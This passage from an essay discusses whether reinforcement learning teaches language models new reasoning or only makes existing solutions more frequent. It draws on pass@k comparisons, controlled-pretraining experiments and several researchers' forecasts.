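nost answered by describing reasoning as a game between a "babbler", which produces plausible arguments, and a "critic", which stops to check them and rejects most. GPT-3 had only the babbler. Once it had started a bad argument it could not go back, so it carried on as though the argument were good. nost doubted that a transformer would develop a critic of its own, and thought a language model would do better as one part of a larger program.

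This view was roughly right for models trained without large-scale RL. GPT-4o still failed most AIME problems, whereas o1 solved most of them. But the view wrongly assumed that the critic had to be separate from the model. When R1-Zero writes "wait" and abandons a line of argument, the same network is both generating the argument and criticizing it, and RL made it do this far more often.

The essay comes close to the missing step of large-scale RL after pretraining, but it proposes RL as a way to measure ability. In it, nost complained that prompts test ability poorly, because a language model is trained to guess how a text continues, mistakes included. As a better test, nost suggested building the model into an RL agent and seeing what the agent could do with it, as a scientist puts food at the end of a maze to find out what a mouse can do. But nost suspected that further training mostly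 makes a pretrained model's existing patterns more prominent, since adjusting a small part of the weights worked about as well as adjusting all of them.

### Whether RL adds ability or draws it out

Researchers have tested that suspicion on reasoning models. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL by giving both many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. An invented example with two problems shows why the choice of $k$ matters:

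| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average with 1 attempt | 6% | 45% |
| Average with 256 attempts | 99.7% | 50% |

RL has made this model far more useful to someone who asks once, but there are now fewer kinds of problem it can solve at all. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. After RL, models did better with one attempt, in some cases by nearly 30 percentage points. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then did better. With 128 attempts at each problem on one mathematics test, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems before RL than after it.

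Lucky guesses could explain such a result, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The original model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 school mathematics problems they checked. They concluded that this kind of RL makes models find existing solutions more efficiently but doesn't teach new ways of reasoning, which imitating a stronger model could do.

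This was a serious challenge to claims like DeepSeek's, but the mathematics models had at most 32 billion weights, and many had received RL only on standard sets of school and competition problems. Yue and colleagues themselves called for larger-scale RL with longer interaction. Earlier evidence also points against their finding, since in 2022 expert iteration had raised the share of competition problems that the Lean team's model proved within 64 attempts.

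Experiments with controlled pretraining help explain the disagreement. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that RL helped most when a model had seen some difficult material in pretraining but had not mastered it. In that case RL raised pass@128 by more than 22 percentage points on problems harder than any in the pretraining data. RL added little when pretraining had already covered most of the difficult material.

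Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question has no general answer, because the effect of RL depends on what a model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, RL can make them common. If it has the necessary skills but can't combine them, RL may teach it how. Qu cites an experiment in which models that knew two functions, $f$ and $g$, learned through RL to compute $f(g(x))$. If the model lacks the skills themselves, RL alone can do little.

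RL may fail to improve a model that already has every skill a task requires. In tests on three small language models, Qu found that some of them could do each step of a task reliably but gained nothing from RL, because they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of examples showing how to combine the steps was enough to get RL working.

In her 2021 post, Cotra expected RL to draw out abilities that models already had, but in her 2022 post she expected it to build new ones. Both expectations can be right, for different models and tasks.
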